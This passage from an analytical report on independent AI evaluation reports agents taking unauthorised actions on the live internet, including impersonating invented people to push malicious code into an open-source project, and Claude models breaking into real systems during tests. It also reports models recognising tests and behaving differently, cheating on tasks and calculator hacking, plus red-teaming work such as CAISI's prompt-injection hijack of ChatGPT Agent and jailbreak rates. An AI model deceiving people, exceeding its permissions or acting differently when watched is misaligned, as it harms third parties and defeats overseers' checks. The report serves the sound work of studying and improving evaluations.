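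The choice of problems also affects the score. A model that solves 40 per cent of the easier problems and 5 per cent of the harder ones scores 22.5 per cent on an even mixture, but only about 14 per cent if three-quarters of the problems are hard. Nobody outside the two organisations can say how much each of these differences contributed, because nobody has published a test that changes one at a time.

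Epoch's result contradicted many readers' belief that the o3 they could buy would score about 25 per cent, but it didn't show that OpenAI's figure was false. A developer could prevent this confusion by publishing, with every score, the model version, the amount of computing used and the list of problems.

FrontierMath was also less independent than its authorship suggests. Epoch wrote the benchmark and ran its own test, but OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, with only a small set held back by Epoch. The low score is some reassurance, since a released model that had memorised the solutions should have done much better than 10 per cent.

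### Government testers and safeguards

In May 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, first in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and later in GPT-5. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account, the two teams met roughly weekly. AISI received non-public tools and specially configured versions of the systems, and it attacked a safeguard again after OpenAI strengthened it.

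The special configurations save time. If a product has three layers of protection and the outermost one bans an account after a few suspicious messages, a tester may spend weeks opening new accounts and learn nothing about the inner layers. With the ban switched off, the tester can examine those layers on the first day. But an attack found this way may be harder for a real criminal to carry out, as OpenAI acknowledged about some of the failures that AISI's access exposed.

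OpenAI said that AISI sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and that the work led to changes in its monitoring, product settings and enforcement. The reports were evidence that the original safeguards had serious holes, and AISI helped OpenAI close some of them. But a repaired safeguard that withstands the same attack has passed a test the developer has already seen. New attacks are needed to check whether the repair works more generally, which is a good reason to keep the testers for another round.

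The US equivalent of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In July 2025 it found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's engineers first thought that other protections made these flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent through text it reads, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is an unusually clear case of an outsider contradicting a developer, because both sides could watch the attack work.

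CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without the developer's cooperation because the Chinese company lets anyone download them. In a 2025 evaluation, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

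DeepSeek had already warned, in its *Nature* paper on the original R1, that jailbreaks could get the model to produce dangerous content. CAISI confirmed this for a newer version, measured how often it happened, and compared the result with American models. The comparison is not entirely even, because people could use two of those models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, only through their makers' services, which may add protections that a downloaded model lacks. CAISI also belongs to a government that openly wants American AI to lead. But DeepSeek can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so anyone who doubts the figures can repeat the tests.

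Staff from METR have attacked another kind of safeguard, the internal systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents for misbehaviour. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems in early 2026. Later that year, another METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. METR reports in its list of publications that both projects found new vulnerabilities. Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, but each took one or two people only a few weeks.

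### Unauthorised actions in AISI's tests

In a set of cybersecurity tests in 2026, AISI deliberately gave AI agents access to the live internet and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs, and that 17 of these involved Claude Mythos 5. One agent offered malicious code to a genuine open-source project and posed as invented people to win the maintainer's approval. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

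Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this episode, and three others that Anthropic had found in its own records, partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, and AISI's finding added evidence that they could lead to action against real people.

Anthropic later ran simulations to see whether newer models had improved. According to eWeek, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of the runs, down from roughly 80 per cent for an earlier Mythos model. These figures are far higher than AISI's 10 runs in 122, or 8 per cent, but they don't contradict it, because the two organisations counted different actions in different settings. A simulation can start at a point where the model has an opportunity to misbehave, whereas many of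 AISI's agents may never have reached one.

After the incidents, Anthropic paused some outside cybersecurity tests and released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's usual pre-release testing. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on AISI's tests in the next version's system card, so the published evidence again included AISI's work by November.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reasoning

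Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which argue from many kinds of evidence that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reviews parts of that argument. Its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later disaster. Anthropic called this risk very low but not negligible. METR read the full text of the report and some private material, and agreed with that assessment.

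During the next review, Anthropic revised a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the 11 February 2026 version and then the revised version from 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in the first version generally clear but asked for more analysis in places. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see how Anthropic's argument changed.

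In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic claimed that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low, relying partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) accepted this conclusion in May but rejected the argument for it. It objected that the survey's sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research well before it could do all of it.

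METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if Anthropic's report had been the only evidence. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Rerunning the survey would not have revealed these problems. A reader who saw only that METR "agreed" would have missed most of the review's content.

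These reviews vary in depth. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. When METR reviewed the same report's section on automated research, it also saw extensive private data. A reviewer who works only from the report can find gaps in the reasoning but cannot notice evidence that the developer left out.

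Developers sometimes find faults while preparing for an outside reviewer. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what its models did), Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

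All four incidents happened in test environments built by the same outside partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. A faulty outside test usually wastes some of the developer's time, but these tests affected unrelated organisations.

### A threshold in dispute

A major disagreement in 2026 concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the relevant threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Progress in AI capabilities must be at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI.

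Anthropic states in its system cards that it has not crossed the threshold, and cites outside testing in support. For Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that METR's testing was consistent with its conclusion that the model remained well below its human engineers. It said much the same of Mythos 5.1. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of pace due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this.

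Six weeks later METR published a much deeper study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It also reports that METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

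METR's two sets of findings can both be right. A pre-release test measures how well a model does certain tasks, while the threshold is about the pace of a whole company. A model can fall well short of a human engineer and still save hundreds of engineers enough time to double their pace. The test results were "consistent with" Anthropic's claim in that they didn't contradict it, but they would probably have looked similar if the claim had been false. Readers who see that phrase in a system card can't judge how much it supports a claim without knowing what result would have been inconsistent.

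METR's range also spans the threshold, so its evidence doesn't settle the question. But Cotra, who works at METR and did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz objected when Anthropic decided a few days later that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered the threshold. Anthropic had told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed what it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's remain quite uncertain about it. Readers therefore can't easily check METR's conclusions against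 the evidence and have to trust its judgement.

### How much a clean result is worth

A common objection to outside testing is that the testers get too little time and access for a clean result to mean much. The arithmetic supports it. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a safeguard has a serious hole, and that a skilled attacker would need 100 hours on average to find it. If the attacker is equally likely to find it in any hour, the chance of missing it in t hours is

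Pr[miss] = e^(−t/100)

A ten-hour test would miss the hole about 90 per cent of the time, so a clean result lowers the chance that the hole exists only from 50 to 47.5 per cent. If better access let the attacker work ten times faster, a clean ten-hour test would lower it to 27 per cent. At the original speed, a clean 400-hour test would lower it to less than 2 per cent.

The best reply to the objection about short tests and limited access is that they make outsiders less likely to find a fault, but don't make a fault they do find any less real. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, for example, would have been just as convincing if it had taken only an afternoon.

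The same asymmetry applies to tests of dangerous abilities, though here the worrying result is a success. AISI has two "cyber ranges", simulated networks that an AI agent tries to break into. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that no model had completed the "Cooling Tower" range until a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Those three successes show that the model can complete the range, but give only a rough idea of how often, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 65 per cent. Earlier models' failures were weaker evidence of inability, because a better scaffold or more computing power might have changed the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, which can miss what a model does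 with tools and several hours to work.

A fault found in testing counts against a safety claim only if it is in the system the claim describes. AISI said its test with open internet access and no cyber safeguards did not reflect commercial use. The 19 unauthorised actions are therefore strong evidence of how the agents behaved in that set-up, but they don't show that the product on sale would do the same. The method for deciding whether a system passed or failed (the oracle) also has to be right, as OpenAI's trouble with its automatic grader shows.

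A single jailbreak is enough to refute a claim that nobody can get past a safeguard. Refuting a claim that failures are rare takes several failures or a much larger sample, because even a system that fails on only one request in 1,000 will sometimes fail during a short test.

Access to a model's reasoning and to information about its training can make clean results more useful by ruling out other explanations for them. When METR tested GPT-5, it tried to determine whether the model was deliberately doing badly, as a model that recognises a test might. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks that a tester with only a public chat window could not have made. An automated review of the model's written reasoning suggested that it was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and found many instances of cheating. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about how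 it had trained and handled the model, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

Some critics think outside evaluation puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because it lets a developer proceed unless an outsider can demonstrate a danger. AISI says its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of whether a system is safe. The criticism is fair when a company treats a short test that found no danger as permission to release a model. It applies much less to METR's reviews, in which the developer has to argue that its model is safe and METR looks for flaws in the argument.

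### What companies did about the findings

Finding a fault makes a system safer only if somebody fixes it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published at Harvard in November 2026, is the largest attempt to find out how often that happens. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading AI models. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety policies.

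Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86 per cent), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company took a particular measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and said publicly that it was responding to the finding.

Under this demanding definition, a developer that quietly fixed a jailbreak would count as not having responded, so the 86 per cent is not the share of findings that companies ignored. Other cases are hard to classify. After Anthropic's tests in 2025 found OpenAI's models too willing to help with misuse, OpenAI replied that GPT-5 was much better in this respect. But OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the two companies published their results, and it attributed the improvement partly to its own new training technique, so it is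 hard to tell from the outside whether Anthropic's findings changed anything. The study also has no comparison group, and companies may be no better at documenting how they respond to faults they find themselves.

When a developer fixes a published fault without announcing it, customers can't tell whether the fault still exists, and the tester doesn't know whether to look again. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues more broadly that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate.

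The Belfer Center found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some effect on policy, but only one led to binding government action. It suggests borrowing from the rules for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, where formal procedures can require a company to respond to a finding and let someone verify the repair. The old Ada scheme had a simple version of this, because a vendor couldn't sell a compiler to defence projects until the compiler passed the tests.

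## Test results that did not hold in new settings

Every vehicle sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a 2015 notice from California's air regulator, CARB. Volkswagen's diesel cars got their certificates because they met the pollution limits in laboratory tests.

The International Council on Clean Transportation's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes the study that raised doubts about Volkswagen's diesel emissions. The council hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on the road. The engineers fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on set routes in California. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington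 State. Two of the cars also ran on rollers in the California Air Resources Board's laboratory. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxides as the federal standard allowed, and another emitted 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that Volkswagen installed software that detected an emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test. Because the software responded to the test conditions regardless of who ran the test, independent laboratories following the official procedure would also have reported clean cars. Volkswagen's own engineers would have found the higher emissions if they had measured them on the road. The university's independence mattered because its engineers were free to publish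 what they found.

A gap between laboratory and road emissions does not prove cheating. In WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017), Dan Carder, one of the engineers, said that trip averages three or four times the laboratory figure would not be surprising. A factor of 35 is far above that range, but a factor of 5 is only slightly above it, so the road measurements alone could not establish what Volkswagen had done.

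An AI model's test score can also fail to carry over to real use. The test may have been in the model's training data, the model may detect that it is being tested, or its behaviour may change with the language, scaffold or model version.

### Tests the model has seen before

Language models learn from public text, which can include the questions and answers of public tests. One way to check for this is to see whether scores fall on new questions of the same kind, which must be as hard as the old ones for the comparison to work. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this with GSM1k, a new set of problems modelled on GSM8K, a popular public test. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time lost little.

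SWE-bench, a 2023 test of programming ability, had a more complicated problem. Its tasks, like those Ahmed and colleagues used, are bug reports and feature requests that developers have already resolved, in this case from 12 open-source Python projects. Hidden tests check the model's changes. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. AI developers then quoted scores on it in most major releases, and OpenAI used it to track progress under its safety framework.

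In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers stop reporting those scores. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
| --- | --- |
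| Tests required a particular implementation that the request did not specify | 35.5% |
| Tests checked for features that the request did not mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

Most of these tests don't correctly determine whether a solution works. For example, one request asked for a tool to read Python's type hints, and the tests failed any solution that lacked a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the request.

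The 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for o3. But it amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4 per cent. If those problems cannot be solved without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84 per cent. The best published score was already 80.9 per cent.

Some models did have information that was missing from the task requests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the request did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the release notes that had introduced it. A test that checks for unrequested details like this rewards a model for having memorized the original fix.

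OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of one task and its fix when given only the task's ID number, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact fix. These examples show that all three models had been trained on some of the answers, but OpenAI did not estimate how much this raised their scores. Hiding SWE-bench's tests from the model during each attempt gave little protection, because the projects, their tests and their fixes were on the public internet.

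OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks that found about 30 per cent were broken. AI agents working with a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. By the engineers' count, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks making up at least 14 per cent of all the tasks. Some of those passes can be explained by tests that accept an incomplete fix, which is one way a task can be broken.

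### Private entries on a public leaderboard

A test that takes new questions every day can still repeat some of them, which may make it easier to learn. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people type any question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that 7.3 per cent of the questions they had from December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

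Singh and colleagues objected mainly that some companies tested many variants of a model before release and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants in the weeks before it launched Llama 4. To see how much this practice could raise a score, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

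LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but keeping the higher of two noisy scores still inflates the result, as the earlier arithmetic on picking the best score showed. The dispute is about how much. Singh and colleagues used a simulation, and their paper gives two different figures for the gain, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that these gains depended on how much Singh and colleagues assumed the variants differed. Its own simulation, based on real votes, gave a gain of about 11 points from 50 identical entries with 3,000 votes each. LMArena added that even this gain would disappear as new votes came in after release.

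LMArena's note *Feedback on Figure 7* distinguishes model variants that score well by luck from those that are better, and argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. New votes remove the luck, but a variant may be better only at pleasing the people who vote on LMArena, and more votes from the same people won't reveal that.

Singh and colleagues tested this by training three versions of a small model on different amounts of Arena data. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5 per cent of contests against a standard opponent on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena questions. The version trained on a mixture containing 70 per cent Arena data won 49.9 per cent, but scored slightly lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test (65.9 per cent, compared with 66.5). LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the gain on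 the real leaderboard could differ. Still, the experiment shows that a model can improve greatly on one kind of question without improving in general.

LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the Llama 4 model on its site had been customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. It added the publicly available version to the leaderboard. Until then, people who downloaded Llama 4 could have mistaken the customised version's score for that of the version they had.

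*The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses that eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. LMArena says that any company could test as many variants as it had capacity for, and that Cohere had tested more than OpenAI or xAI that year. It also agreed that if a company tests more than ten variants at once, the released model's score will be marked "provisional" until the model has received 2,000 new votes. Willison thought LMArena's first response had avoided the main point, that companies could hide their lower scores.

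### Models that recognise a test

AI models can learn to detect tests without anyone intending it, since tests often look different from ordinary requests. Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests because the company wrote software to do so.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell tests from real use in 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions. It reports the results as AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Needham and colleagues (2025) reported scores of up to 0.83 with a different collection of records.

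These figures are closer to an upper limit than to a measure of what models do unprompted, because the researchers asked the question directly, and it may never come up while a model is working on a task. The real sessions came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's private traffic.

Researchers can also count how often models mention, without being asked, that they might be in a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed models in a simulated AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 said it might be in a test in 12.7 per cent of cases when it answered directly and 17.1 per cent when it reasoned first. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5 and 36.3 per cent. The rate depends heavily on the test. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic had reported that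 such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent during Sonnet 4.5's training.

A model may have detected that it is being tested even if its output doesn't mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models as they processed prompts from tests and from real use. In all six, a simple classifier could use that activity alone to distinguish the two kinds of prompt, with an AUROC above 0.7. The information was therefore present inside the models, though they did not necessarily use it.

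AISI tried to make its tests harder to recognise by copying the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This worked well on ordinary programming tasks. When models were asked which of two sessions was the test, the best model was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the models still recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests, probably because the tasks themselves were unusual. This is difficult to fix because the most dangerous situations also rarely occur in real use.

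Souly and colleagues point out that this kind of suspicion might matter less than it seems. If a model would also suspect a test when it met such a task in real use, its behaviour in the test could still be a fair guide to its behaviour there. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) provides some support for this. Models whose instructions said that they were in real use still put the probability of a test at 15 to 55 per cent.

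Evidence suggests that recognising a test can change what a model does. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test changed the models' safety-related behaviour. A model might behave well because it thinks somebody is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing is real. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to invent a false identity and use it to apply for a US social security number. The agent did so, called the task a simulation, and advised using such simulations responsibly.

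This weakens a clean result from any tester. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real tasks of some kind, but never when it recognises a test. If it can't recognise any of 300 tests, the chance that it passes them all is

0.95³⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 5 million

If it recognises nine tests in ten, it misbehaves in only 0.5 per cent of them, and the chance becomes

0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 22 per cent

A second tester with another 300 tests would cut the 22 per cent chance of passing to about 5 per cent, but a model that recognises every test would still always pass. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's terms, the two suites then share a false assumption, even if they were written independently.

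AISI found no sabotage by any of the four models it tested. AISI called this only initial evidence, because a model might still commit sabotage when it was confident it would not be caught.

### New languages, tools and versions

A model may behave differently outside a test even if it has never seen the test and does not recognise it. An international network of government AI safety institutes has studied this in joint exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published exercises, held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and reports finding no later one.

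*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the network's multilingual tests of two older models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages and judged whether the answers were acceptable. On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time and the other 73.7 per cent. Every language came within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result.

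An English test gave a reasonable idea of a model's average in other languages but was a poor guide to particular safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreak attempts acceptably. On questions about private information, both models scored lower in English than in their best other language, by about 8 per cent for one and about 14 per cent for the other.

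The method of grading answers can also fail in a new setting. An AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful details. Reviewers in Canada found that a prompt about copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* no longer tested misuse there, because the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

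In the next exercise, the models acted as agents with tools instead of just answering questions. Seah and colleagues report that one model passed 33 to 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed 14 to 35 per cent. The best results in the earlier chat tests were about 99 per cent.

The whole drop cannot be attributed to the change from chat to tools, because the models and topics also changed. Some of the failures were also not dangerous, since an agent could fail by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to use its tools. Agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English. The figures still show that a good chat score is weak evidence about an agent.

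Another part of the same exercise tested the scaffold's effect more cleanly by keeping the models and tasks the same. Institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia gave two open-weight models 119 hacking tasks. Neither rewording the agents' instructions nor removing one of their tools had a significant effect on success. The agents often worked around the missing tool, for example by running Python from the command line when they lost the separate Python tool. On the easier set of tasks, however, losing the Python tool increased one model's token use 13-fold and the other's 120-fold. An evaluator with a tighter token limit might have seen many more failures.

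Chance also made individual results unreliable. On 57 per cent of the exercises in the easier set, one model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. The other model had mixed results on 49 per cent. With one attempt per exercise, an evaluator could have mistaken chance for an effect of the scaffold.

A new version of a model can also change the results. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in real ChatGPT conversations. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 11 of these rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Rates often varied more while a single model was in use than they did from one model to the next, so the new model does not explain all of the change. Users ask for different things from week to week, and OpenAI changes the instructions that ChatGPT runs with.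 A measured rate can therefore go out of date even if the model stays the same.

Customers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further for their own purposes. The experiment with Arena data showed that such training can double one score while barely changing another, so an earlier safety result may not apply to the fine-tuned model.

### What evaluators can do and what it costs

Evaluators can keep their tests secret and replace them often, so that models are less likely to have seen them. Good tests take a lot of work to make, though. Experts carried out about 5,100 reviews to select the problems for SWE-bench Verified, and the benchmark still contained at least 82 faulty problems. OpenAI now favours tests that specialists write privately, but calls this approach resource-intensive.

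Secret tests are also harder for others to check. Because one test was public, OpenAI could show that it wrongly required the name "get_annotation". In a secret suite, the same mistake would look like a failure by the model, and the developer couldn't show that the test was at fault. An evaluator could let a second outside group inspect the suite, but then more people might leak it. The evaluator could also publish the tests after retiring them, but would then have to pay for new ones.

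Replacing tests makes results harder to compare over time. Singh and colleagues simulated a leaderboard of four models whose mix of questions changed halfway through. When one model left at that point, the final ranking changed. Rerunning the old models on the new questions would avoid this, but it costs more, and some old models are no longer available.

To stop a model from recognising a test, an evaluator needs conditions closer to real use, as in the Volkswagen study; new questions are not enough. The Volkswagen study was cheap, with an award of about $69,387, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

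OpenAI has tested new models on real ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues cut each conversation off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. For types of misbehaviour whose rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. In the categories where they could compare it with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the method was right 92 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for the prompts. The models suspected they were being tested about as often as they did in real use.

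The worst prediction, for a kind of cheating that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", was off by a factor of 21. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as tools that worked differently. Rare behaviour is also hard to detect. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing something that happens once in 100,000 replies, an evaluator needs about 300,000 replies and a grader that can recognise it.

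This kind of test also uses people's private conversations. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who had allowed it. It left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so its results are weaker evidence about those uses. Outsiders usually can't get such records, but Williams and colleagues found that WildChat, a public collection of conversations, still gave useful though weaker predictions. Testing agents with real tools is riskier, as AISI found when its agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

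The easiest measure is for evaluators to state where a result applies by naming the model version, scaffold, languages, dates and number of attempts. Li and colleagues suggest also reporting how easily models recognise the test. However, the claim then covers much less. A developer with ten languages, three scaffolds and four versions a year has 120 combinations to test, and 300 tests of each would mean grading 36,000 answers. Most evaluators will test a few combinations and have to say that the others are untested. Certifying only that Volkswagen's diesels met the standard on laboratory rollers would have been accurate, but regulators would still not have known what the cars emitted on the road.

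## Evidence on whether evaluators stay independent

Most auditors need repeat business from the companies they check, because those companies choose and pay them. The engineers who measured Volkswagen's exhaust on the road didn't depend on Volkswagen in this way. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor. They knew of no market that worked this way, so they created one with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India.

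### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports the readings to the regulator. Under the scheme's safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

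Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, many auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues chose about half of them at random and changed how they were audited. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the audit found. Staff from engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how close their readings were to the repeat readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate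 quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The table gives the share of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the study's regression results.

| System | According to the auditor | According to the repeat reading | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
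| Reformed | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Under the usual system, false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For soot and dust from boilers, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings.

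Some audit firms worked under both the original and reformed systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported more violations at plants in the reformed system, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. A company that hires a reputable evaluator may therefore still get a lenient report if the evaluator depends on it for future work.

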